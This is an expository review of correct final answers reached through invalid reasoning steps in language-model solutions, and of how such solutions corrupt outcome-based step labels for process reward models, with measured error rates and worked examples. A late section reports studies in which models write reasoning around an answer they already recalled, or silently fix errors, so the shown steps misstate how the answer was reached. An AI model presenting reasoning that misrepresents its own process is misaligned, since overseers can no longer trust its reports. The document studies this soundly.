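# Correct final answers reached through flawed reasoning steps, and what they do to step labels made from outcomes

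## Final answers, reasoning steps and the labels put on them

Language models usually solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning, and a solution can end in the right answer even though part of the reasoning is wrong. People do this too. Here is a short reduction of a fraction:

1. The answer is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, so cancel them.
3. That leaves 1/4.

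The result is correct, but step 2 is invalid because digits are not factors. The same move would wrongly turn 16/65 into 1/5. Weisstein, in *Anomalous Cancellation*, lists only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the trick works (the others are 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). The error is easy to miss. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells the story of a lecturer who cancelled the sixes in front of a class of engineering students, none of whom commented for more than a minute and a half.

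A grader who looks only at the last line gives this solution full marks. Much of the training and testing of language models on mathematics works that way, because comparing two answers is easier than checking an argument. When researchers also use final answers to label individual steps, a flawed step like the cancellation can be labeled good simply because a right answer came after it.

### Steps and final answers

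A *step* is a segment of a written solution, usually a paragraph, that a grader judges as a unit. Researchers commonly split solutions at blank lines, so step boundaries depend partly on how a solution happens to be formatted. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *ProcessBench*, a collection of model solutions in which experts marked the first error. Some solutions had blank lines throughout, while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph, so they had a language model redo the paragraph breaks before annotators saw the text.

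A step is *valid* if its claims are true and follow from the problem and the earlier steps, with the needed justification. Zheng and colleagues listed several kinds of failure in their instructions to annotators: a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction or unwarranted assumption, a misapplied concept, and a missing condition or justification. So a step can state something true and still be invalid. For example, a step that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 is invalid because cancelling digits doesn't justify the result, even though the equation is true.

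A *final-answer check* compares only the last answer with a reference answer and ignores the reasoning steps. For GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, every answer is an integer, so matching two strings is enough. Harder problems have answers such as fractions, expressions or sets, which need software to compare. The routine in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) is fairly typical. It extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it and compares it with the reference as text. If the texts differ, it passes both to a library that tests whether they are equivalent. The Skywork team examined several such checkers by hand and found that two of them had higher rates of both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Even the checker they chose can fail on unusual formatting, so final-answer labels are slightly noisy even as judgments of the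 answer alone.

A *flawed correct-answer solution* passes the final-answer check but contains at least one invalid step. The *process error rate* is the share of solutions with correct final answers that are flawed in this way.

### Two kinds of reward model

A reward model scores another model's output, either to pick the best of several attempts or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early one for mathematics. For each training problem, the researchers sampled 100 solutions, marked each as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to predict the mark. They noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and so enter the training data as good examples.

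Such a verifier is now called an *outcome reward model* (ORM). A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained on labels for individual steps and scores each step of a solution. Both names go back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022).

The usual test of either kind is *best-of-N*: sample N solutions to a problem, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and see whether its final answer is right. A PRM produces many scores per solution, so someone has to decide how to combine them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply them. If the model gives step *i* the probability *p*ᵢ of being correct, the score of an *n*-step solution is

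*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

which stands for the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each come out at about 0.60, and one step at 0.1 sinks the whole solution. Best-of-N still grades the winner by its final answer, so a PRM earns nothing in this test for turning down a flawed correct-answer solution.

### Where step labels come from

To train a PRM, researchers need *process labels*, that is, marks on single steps. There are three main sources, and each has its own cost:

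- Human annotators can read the solution and mark its steps, which is slow and expensive: for ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues needed three to five people with doctoral-level mathematics for each solution, and they still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for want of agreement.
- A second language model can act as judge and mark the steps, which is much cheaper but puts the judge's own mistakes into the labels: when the team behind *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for training systems that search for information before they answer, re-marked 50 of its judge's cases by hand, the two sets of step labels agreed 84% of the time.
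- Researchers can sample continuations from a step (*rollouts*) and count how many reach the correct final answer, which takes no human reading but a lot of computing: Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran eight continuations per step, so a ten-step solution can need eighty.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used rollouts to build a whole training set without human annotators, and the approach is still in use. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (October 2026) applied it to models that write software tests. The researchers checked 450 of the step labels by hand and corrected 46.

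A formal checker can also label steps that can be translated into logic. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes doing this with Z3, an automatic solver. Most work on step labels is in mathematics and code, where a calculation is either right or wrong. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a given text, reports that errors in ordinary prose are more ambiguous and that PRMs from the formal domains transfer poorly to it.

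### Why annotators mark only the earliest error

After an error in a solution, it is unclear what "correct" should mean for the steps that follow. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that finds x = 2 when x is 3. Suppose the next step doubles x and gets 4. The arithmetic is right and the step follows from the previous one, but the result is wrong because 2x is 6. Careful annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to mark this step correct. Annotators usually avoid the question by marking only the earliest error. In ProcessBench, the whole annotation is the position of the first erroneous step, or −1 if there is none.

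Researchers differ on how to treat the steps after the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues mark the first mistake and every later step as incorrect, which is consistent with their label's meaning, "the steps so far are correct". Lightman and colleagues supervise their process reward model only up to the first incorrect step. Zhang and colleagues, who use rollout labels, delete everything after the first step labelled incorrect to avoid confusing the model in training.

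Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons. The first is that marking the location of the first mistake adds little work, because without an answer key, a labeller already has to look for that mistake to decide whether a solution is correct. The second is a fair comparison with outcome labels. Both kinds of label show that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, and the process label also shows where it is. For a correct solution, they argue, both kinds show that every step is correct. This holds only if "correct" covers the reasoning as well as the final answer. When a solution reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, the final-answer check wrongly implies that every step is correct.

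### The first measurements

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervision of final answers with supervision of steps, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They reported the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, separately, a process error rate they call trace error. Trace error is the share of problems with a correct final answer where the solution has at least one incorrect step. They kept the two rates apart for safety reasons, because bad reasoning is easy to filter out when it leads to a wrong answer but much harder when it leads to a right one.

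To measure the process error rate, human annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained an incorrect statement, or one that the model would have to undo before it could reach the correct solution. Of 91 candidates, 21 became annotators after a qualification test. They rated 200 correct-answer solutions for each system, and two of them rated each solution.

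The systems differed in how the model learned and in how it chose among 96 sampled solutions. Some learned by imitating the human-written solutions in GSM8K. For the others, the researchers sampled solutions, kept the ones with the right final answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process, without ever training on the human-written solutions.

| Training | Choice among samples | Process error rate (%) | Wrong final answers (%) |
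|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the ORM | ORM | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the PRM | PRM | 3.8 | 12.9 |

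With majority voting, the first two systems get nearly the same share of final answers right, but the one trained only on final answers reaches its right answers through bad reasoning far more often. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. That system works out six masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

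The paper's headline result is a fall in process error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work on a different, larger model, PaLM-540B, which had seen only a few worked examples in its prompt, so the fall is not the effect of a single change in training. The 3.4% is the result for the system that used reinforcement learning against the ORM. The paper's conclusion attributes it to selection by a PRM, but the results table lists 3.5% for that method.

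The gap between those two systems is not meaningful. The 3.4% figure is about seven of 200 solutions, and it averages two raters who often disagreed. It would be 0.0% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% if one rater was enough. The comparison between learning from final answers and learning from human-written solutions is more reliable. The system that learned from final answers alone does worse under either way of counting, both with a majority vote and with an ORM.

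How much the raters disagreed matters for everything that later researchers built on such labels. Two raters gave the same verdict on whether a correct-answer solution was free of errors 87% of the time, which sounds high. But most of these solutions are free of errors, so raters would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Uesato and colleagues report κ = 0.34, which puts chance agreement at about 80%. On the training data, where the task was to find the first incorrect step and where many solutions had wrong final answers, kappa was 0.915. Their explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer tends to have a fairly clear-cut mistake in it, while a doubtful step on the way to a right answer can be more subtle. Human judgement is at its least reliable on flawed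 correct-answer solutions.

One result supports the use of outcome labels. The ORM in this study also made a prediction after every step, and each step's training label was whether the whole solution had reached the right answer. Yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, and with the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. They also warn that this may depend on the domain, because in these problems a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

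### How PRM800K was made

Most later work uses a human-labelled set from OpenAI as its reference. Lightman and colleagues moved from grade-school problems to MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems, and hired people to label each step of solutions written by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, easy to verify and moves the solution forward; a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress; every other step is negative. The labels therefore measure progress and ease of verification as well as validity. The labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route.

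In the first phase of data collection, labellers compared alternative next steps. This produced about 5% of the data and was tedious because the alternatives were repetitive. In the main phase, labellers worked through complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. They first had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test.

The team ranked the model's solutions with its current best PRM and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong final answer. It then retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process over ten rounds. A high-scoring solution with a wrong answer must contain at least one step that the PRM scored incorrectly, so labelling that step improves the PRM more than labelling an obvious mistake. The full collection holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the team removed quality-control items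 and unfinished tasks, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained, hence the name PRM800K.

Because of that choice, only 14.2% of the solutions reach the correct final answer. PRM800K therefore has many examples of mistakes that lead to wrong answers but few of mistakes that don't, and it can't be used to estimate a process error rate.

The PRM trained on these labels scored 78.2% on 500 held-out MATH problems in a best-of-N test and clearly beat the ORM, but the two had trained on different data. For a cleaner comparison, Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: step labels from the large PRM, whole-solution labels from the large PRM, and whole-solution labels from the final-answer check. Step labels did best by a clear margin, and the PRM's whole-solution labels worked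 noticeably better than those from the final-answer check. Lightman and colleagues explain the second gap by saying that the PRM gives better labels to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. This suggests that such solutions do real damage in an ORM's training data, though the judge was itself a model, and they add that MATH arguably overstates the problem.

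## How often correct answers contain invalid steps

Uesato and colleagues measured process error only on grade-school problems, and PRM800K can't provide a rate for harder ones. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built to test whether models can find the first error in a solution, provides much of the missing data. Among solutions with correct final answers, experts found an error in about one in thirty for grade-school problems and about half for olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH set.

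### Twelve models, four problem sets

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public test sets: GSM8K, MATH, and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which include problems up to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. A language model compared each final answer with the reference, and the team selected equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for each of the other three sets.

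Three experts first read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth read it, until three agreed on a verdict. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly ones on which no three of the five experts agreed.

In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues, also from the Qwen team at Alibaba, annotated solutions with correct final answers from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table shows the process error rates from both studies.

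| Problem set | ProcessBench (twelve models) | Zhang and colleagues (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 5.1% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 11.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 27.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 43.4% |

The four sets rank in the same order in both studies, but the rates match less closely. The GSM8K figure in ProcessBench is based on only seven solutions, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, a range that includes the other study's 5.1%. The margin of error on Omni-MATH is about four points either way, far too small to change the overall pattern.

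Length explains little of the rise, although longer solutions have more places to go wrong. GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench average about five steps and Omni-MATH solutions about eight. If a step on Omni-MATH were as likely to be wrong as a step on GSM8K, about 5.5% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers would be flawed, but 51.8% are. Zheng and colleagues also found higher rates on harder problems for every model, and no model was much worse than the rest.

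The reverse case, in which a solution had a wrong final answer but the experts found no error in it, occurred less than 1% of the time. These cases were mostly olympiad problems, and the team discarded them too. So a wrong final answer is strong evidence that a solution contains a mistake, but a right final answer to a hard problem is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### What the percentages count

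The 51.8% rate covers very different failures, from false statements to missing justifications. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a missing justification. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 whenever x lies between 0 and 1.

1. The model assumes that the polynomial equals 1 at x = 0, −1 at x = 1/2 and 1 at x = 1.
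2. It solves for the coefficients and gets 8x² − 8x + 1, so the sum is 8 + 8 + 1 = 17.
3. It checks that this polynomial stays within the bounds and concludes that 17 is the maximum.

The calculations and the answer are correct, but the solution shows only that 17 is possible. It gives no reason why another polynomial couldn't do better, which is the hard part of the problem. Wang and colleagues class this as a logical error.

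ProcessBench's annotators didn't record the type of each error, because Zheng and colleagues considered errors too hard to classify. The 51.8% therefore can't be divided into gaps like this one and false statements. Both belong in the count if a valid step needs its justification. The rate for false statements alone is probably lower, but ProcessBench doesn't have the data to determine how much lower. The rate also doesn't show how many invalid steps a flawed solution contains, since the annotators stopped at the first.

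The team also gave the experts reference solutions from the original datasets, because even doctoral students of mathematics hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, which made their annotations slower and less reliable. A reference makes it easier to notice a missing case. It could also make a valid but unfamiliar method look wrong, or lead an expert to accept a doubtful step that arrives at the expected result. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

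The discarded solutions are probably a bigger source of uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may come from especially difficult problems and so bias the collection. They report the 30% discard rate for the annotation as a whole. If it also applied to correct-answer solutions on Omni-MATH, the team would have dropped about 214 to keep 500. Including those 214 would have made the process error rate 36% if all were sound and 66% if all were flawed.

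There is some reason to expect the higher side of that range, because the agreement rule seems to have removed more flawed solutions than sound ones. Experts who think a solution is sound all give the same verdict, but experts who think it is flawed must also agree on which step went wrong first. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the solutions eventually marked error-free, but only 47.8% of those marked erroneous. The second group is an imperfect guide because it includes solutions with wrong final answers.

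The process error rate is calculated only from solutions with correct answers, so drawing equal numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't affect it. The equal split does matter when estimating what share of a model's whole output is correct but flawed. For example, a model that answers 40% of Omni-MATH correctly, with a process error rate of 51.8%, would reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning on about 21% of the problems and through fully sound reasoning on about 19%.

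The team also chose the mix of models. It spread the solutions so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models dominated, and it left four less accurate models out of the two olympiad sets. Another mix of similar models would probably have given similar figures. All twelve models date from 2024, and none is a *reasoning model*, which is trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers.

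### Whether more samples help

Sampling many solutions and choosing among them is a common way to get more right answers. Wang and colleagues tested whether it also removes flawed solutions, especially when a reward model chooses. They tested three general Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics on 100 problems from MATH, 100 from Omni-MATH and all 90 from three years of AIME, an American competition.

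They tried four ways of choosing:

- Best-of-N, with an outcome reward model giving the scores.
- A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and then picks the highest-scoring solution for the winning answer.
- Two kinds of tree search, in which a process reward model guides the solution step by step.

For each method, they compared automatic accuracy, which requires only a correct final answer, with manual accuracy, which also requires a human reader to find the reasoning sound. Annotators looked for skipped reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer, so the standard was less strict than ProcessBench's in this respect.

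Both kinds of accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, but the gap between them persisted with every method, so more sampling produced more sound solutions while still letting flawed ones through. Wang and colleagues present the rates as charts, and each point rests on at most 100 problems, so the patterns deserve more weight than any one percentage. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the rate again rose with problem difficulty. On AIME, the general models did much worse than the specialised ones, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters even had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion. The large Llama model more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

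This finding is a little at odds with ProcessBench, where no model stood out. Selection by a reward model or the choice of problems may explain some of the difference. The finding would fit with the lower rates that Zhang and colleagues found on the three harder sets, since the one model they used belongs to the specialised Qwen family.

Flawed solutions do more harm to *pass@N*, a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the right final answer. Researchers often treat it as the ceiling that a perfect way of choosing could reach. Let *s* be the chance that a single sample is correct and sound, and *f* the chance that it is correct but flawed. If the samples are independent, the chance that pass@N counts the problem as solved is

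1 − (1 − *s* − *f*)ᴺ,

while the chance of at least one sound solution is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ.

If a model can never solve a problem soundly (*s* = 0) but reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning in one sample in a hundred (*f* = 0.01), pass@N with 256 samples counts the problem as solved 92% of the time. In the experiments, pass@N had a substantially higher rate of flawed solutions than best-of-N, and its large lead in automatic accuracy shrank when people checked the reasoning. A rollout label that marks a step as correct when any of its continuations reaches the correct answer has the same weakness, because one lucky answer is enough.

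### Reasoning models

Wang and colleagues list the absence of models with long chains of thought as a limitation, and ProcessBench doesn't include such models either. The ProcessBench percentages are still the most detailed figures for mathematics, but they describe models from 2024 and aren't rates for the systems of 2026.

The one human-checked share for 2025 is no lower than the earlier ones. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) used 146 olympiad problems that ask for a specific answer to examine models trained with outcome-based rewards. The final answer was right for 117 of them, or 80%. People checked the reasoning in those 117 cases and found it sound in 49.6%, which works out to 58 sound solutions and 59 flawed ones, a process error rate of 50.4%.

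The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning differed widely between groups of problems. Two groups, from CMO-Preliminary and OpenMathReasoning, account for 104 of the correct answers, and 58 of these had sound reasoning. In the remaining group of 31 problems, the models got 13 answers right, none with sound reasoning. With 117 solutions, the margin of error on the overall rate of 50.4% is about nine points either way. The count also includes incomplete reasoning, so it raises the same question as ProcessBench about gaps and false statements. *Right Is Not Enough* presents the result as a failing of training on outcomes. The overall rate alone can't establish that, but it does show that high answer accuracy and unsound reasoning still occurred together in mid-2025.

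Two other projects from 2025 looked at newer models without producing a comparable human count. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the steps of frontier models' answers to recent open-ended mathematics problems, in order to test automatic verifiers. The time required helps explain why human-checked rates for new models are scarce, because new models come out before experts can finish reading the old ones' answers.

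*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) used language models as judges. It tested 29 models on IneqMath, a collection of inequality problems, and asked each for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". One judge checked the final answer, and four others looked for common flaws in the steps. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five. The difference between answer accuracy and this overall accuracy is the share of solutions that had a correct answer but failed at least one of the step checks, so it depends on the judges.

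False alarms can add up under such a rule. If each of the four step judges wrongly failed 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail. Judges can also miss real flaws. Wang and colleagues collected 453 solutions with human verdicts and tested whether several models could identify those with correct answers but flawed reasoning. The open models did poorly, and GPT-4o's performance was also unsatisfactory. Judges have improved since then, but a rate based on them still needs a human check before anyone compares it with ProcessBench.

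Reasoning models also make it harder to decide what an error rate should count. A long chain of thought may contain a false start that the model later notices and repairs. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked closely at 24 traces that contained a reasoning error and still reached the right answer, and sorted them by how the error related to the conclusion:

| Relation of the error to the conclusion | Traces |
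|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or explicitly repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic error that left the requested conclusion unchanged | 7 |
| A substantive failure in the argument for the answer | 2 |

One of the last two concerned a model of a violin and how a mute on the bridge affects it. The trace correctly stated which way one of the parameters changes but gave no valid argument for it. The answer was correct only because the added mass also lowers that parameter.

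All 24 traces would count as flawed under a rule that looks for the first erroneous step anywhere in the trace, but the argument for the answer fails in only two. These counts come from a set of flawed traces, so they show how serious the errors were, not how often errors occur. The sorting also depends partly on judgement. In a trial of the annotation, annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) draws similar distinctions in its grading instructions, for instance between a slip in an irrelevant part of a solution and an answer that is right by numerical coincidence.

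This complicates comparisons across years. ProcessBench's solutions average fewer than ten steps, which leaves little room to try an approach and abandon it. If experts applied ProcessBench's rule to the full traces of a reasoning model, they would probably mark many mistakes that the model later corrected, and the rate could rise even if the arguments supporting the answers had improved.

### A count from engineering

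The most current figures come from engineering problems rather than mathematics. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark whose present version covers eleven models, nine of them from 2026. Experts wrote 150 problem templates in five branches of engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, writes the question and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. Each model answered 15 versions of every template, 2,250 problems in all.

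One of the benchmark's checks recomputes the calculations a model displays and flags any result that isn't a correct rounding of what the displayed numbers give. For example, it would flag 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the value is 0.95263. The check uses no language model, and it raised no false alarms on the 6,875 calculations it recomputed in the benchmark's own solutions. A domain expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags on models' answers (about 90%) as real slips.

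The table shows results for seven of the eleven models. The answer score is roughly the share of problems answered correctly, with half credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Answer score | Correct answers with a flagged calculation (%) | Calculations checked per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
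| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.950 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 23.2 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 14.7 | 3.8 |

The two models with the best answer scores are almost tied, but one has a flagged calculation in about one in seven of its correct answers and the other in fewer than one in a hundred. A model that shows more arithmetic has more calculations that the check can flag, which helps to explain the 23.2% for Qwen3-235B-2507. The amount of arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.3 shows slightly more than Claude Sonnet 5 and has far fewer flags.

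Reasoning before answering seems to reduce these errors. Gull and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with and without it on a subset of 450 problems. With reasoning, the share of correct answers with a flag fell from 11.7% to 2.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 12.5% to 6.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. The checks cover only the written answer, not the separate reasoning text that some models return, so they don't count mistakes that a model makes and fixes while reasoning.

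The arithmetic check can't detect a wrong principle or a calculation that the model never wrote out, so these percentages are not full process error rates. To measure how much the automatic checks miss, fifteen domain experts labelled the steps of 300 responses from five other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with three experts labelling each response. Together, the arithmetic check and a language model judge found only 36% of the invalid steps that the experts marked in responses with correct final answers. The real share of flawed solutions could therefore be well above the flag rates, but the 36% can't be converted directly into a corrected rate because one solution can contain several invalid steps.

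Of the 178 invalid steps the experts marked behind correct answers, 175 were calculation slips and almost none were wrong principles. These errors are much milder than those found in olympiad problems, probably partly because the problems are of a different kind. In a numerical engineering problem, a wrong formula will usually give a wrong number, while a small slip in one quantity may leave the answer within the accepted rounding. By contrast, in the polynomial problem above, an unproved guess about the extreme case gives exactly 17.

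## How an invalid step can still end in the right answer

An invalid step can end in the right answer in several ways, for example when the step is an unproved guess or when rounding hides a calculation slip. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether the same reasoning would still work if the problem changed slightly, and whether the written text corrects the error before the final answer.

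### Errors that stay in the text

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is an invalid rule that happens to give a true value. To see why it works here, write the fraction as (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*), where *b* is the shared digit. Cancelling gives *a*/*c*, and the two fractions are equal only if

*c*(9*a* + *b*) = 10*ab*.

For 16/64, both sides are 60. For 16/65, the left side is 75 and the right side is still 60, so the rule fails. Nothing in the solution corrects the rule, and a model that relied on it would get almost every other fraction of this kind wrong.

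Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 10 to 50 lie outside the range 20 to 30, counting both ends of each range:

1. From 10 to 50 there are 50 − 10 = 40 numbers.
2. From 20 to 30 there are 30 − 20 = 10 numbers.
3. That leaves 40 − 10 = 30.

The correct counts are 41 and 11, which also differ by 30. Again, the text contains no correction, but whether the errors matter depends on how the problem changes. If only the endpoints change, the two errors still cancel. If the problem also excludes the range 40 to 45, the method gives 25 instead of the correct 24.

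Sometimes a false claim plays no part in the answer. Here is a solution for the sum of the first ten odd numbers:

1. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², so the sum is 100.
2. 100 is also a triangular number.
3. The answer is 100.

Step 2 is false (the nearest triangular numbers are 91 and 105), and no later step corrects it. The error would matter only if a new question depended on the extra claim.

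An unproved claim that happens to be true is harder to spot, because the solution contains no false statement. Take the largest product of two positive numbers that add up to 10:

1. By symmetry, the two numbers must be equal.
2. The largest product is 5 × 5 = 25.

The answer is right, but symmetry alone doesn't justify step 1, and no later step fills the gap. The same argument would give 50 as the largest sum of squares of two non-negative numbers that add up to 10, but the right answer is 100, from 10 and 0.

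Some questions have so few possible answers that bad reasoning often lands on the right one. For example, is 221 prime?

1. 221 ends in 1.
2. Numbers that end in 1 are not prime, so the answer is no.

The answer is right because 221 = 13 × 17, but the same uncorrected reasoning fails for 211, which is prime. A blind guess among *k* equally likely answers is right with probability 1/*k*.

A wrong step can also leave the final answer correct when the question isn't multiple choice. In one physics problem in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the model had to count the eigenvalues (characteristic values of a system) below 14. It wrongly concluded that two of them were identical, but its count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14. With a threshold of 11.8, treating them as identical would have given the wrong count.

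The last of these routes is memory. A model may recall an answer from its training data and then write steps that appear to lead to it. For the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, it might write:

1. There are 100 numbers, and their average is 50.
2. The sum is 5,050.

The average of the numbers from 1 to 100 is 50.5, not 50, and 100 × 50 is 5,000, so the answer 5,050 doesn't follow from step 1. That sum is famous enough for a model to have memorized it. For the sum from 1 to 98, the model would probably have to use the same flawed method, which gives 4,802 instead of 4,851.

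It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a model recalled the answer or corrected a mistake without mentioning it. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) built solutions in which the correct answer comes after an incorrect step, to test automatic graders. One solves 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5 and reaches 2*x* = −10 instead of 2*x* = −12. It then gives the correct answer, *x* = −6, which doesn't follow from 2*x* = −10.

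Some evidence suggests that jumps like this come from memory. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched for errors that a model silently corrects in a later step and found them only where the test problems had probably been in the model's training data.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that in 434 of 697 incorrect traces, the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In some of these, the model stated a number before it began counting and then confirmed it. This shows that models sometimes write reasoning around an answer they already have, but because all of these traces were incorrect, it can't show how often such an answer is right.

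### Errors that the model notices

In long reasoning traces, a model often makes a mistake, notices it and starts again. A short example is 17 × 6 + 5:

1. 17 × 6 = 112.
2. Adding 5 gives 117.
3. Wait: 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so 17 × 6 = 102.
4. The answer is 107.

Here the model corrects the error in the text, and the final answer no longer depends on step 1. On a slightly different problem, getting the right answer depends on whether the model checks its work again.

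Such checks are common. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split 1,260 traces into small steps and link each step to the earlier ones it draws on. There were about 19 checks per trace in the middle of the reasoning and about six of a completed answer. In one trace, the model first calculates the weight of an ethoxy group, OCH₂CH₃, as 16 + 13 = 31, then recalculates it as 16 + 29 = 45 and uses the corrected value.

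When a later step explicitly corrected an earlier one, a language model judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrections as valid. Many of the corrections therefore replaced steps that were already right, and some introduced errors.

A model can also recheck a false claim and keep it. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, reproduce a trace about a point C on a 120° arc between A and B. The model gives angle ACB as 60°, writes "Wait, no", rechecks the argument and gets 60° again. The correct angle is 120°, half of the 240° arc it spans. Searching for words like "wait" would therefore find failed corrections as well as successful ones.

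### Which routes researchers have counted

The 24 flawed physics traces from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* give rough counts of unused, repaired and harmless errors. These three groups account for 22 of the traces, in almost equal numbers. The other two traces reached the right answer by luck, which their questions made easier. One asked for the count below 14, and the other asked in part whether a quantity goes up or down.

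These counts are less certain than they look, because the physicists' labels for the traces often differed from the language models' labels, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24. The rules also excluded claims that were plausible but unproved, so the study can't measure how often an unproved claim turns out to be true.

Lee and colleagues studied far more errors (8,134), though a language model identified them. The errors came from three reasoning models on AIME and on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. On average, 79.6% of the erroneous steps did not feed into any answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% into a wrong one. These averages weight each combination of model and test equally. Pooling all the errors gives about 83%, 6% and 11%.

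The unused errors include some from traces that ended in a wrong answer, so 79.6% is not the share of flawed correct-answer solutions that take this route. To find out why errors went unused, Lee and colleagues read 30 of them:

| Why the error went unused | Errors |
|---|---|
| The model tried a different approach | 12 |
| The model corrected it | 10 |
| The model rejected the assumption behind it | 3 |
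| It was irrelevant to the problem | 2 |
| It was used, but the annotation had missed the link | 3 |

Most of the unused errors were false starts or mistakes that the model corrected. Only two resemble the stray claim about triangular numbers.

The judge also made mistakes. When the researchers checked 153 of the steps it had marked as wrong, 94 were clear errors, 29 were errors to some degree and 30 were not errors at all.

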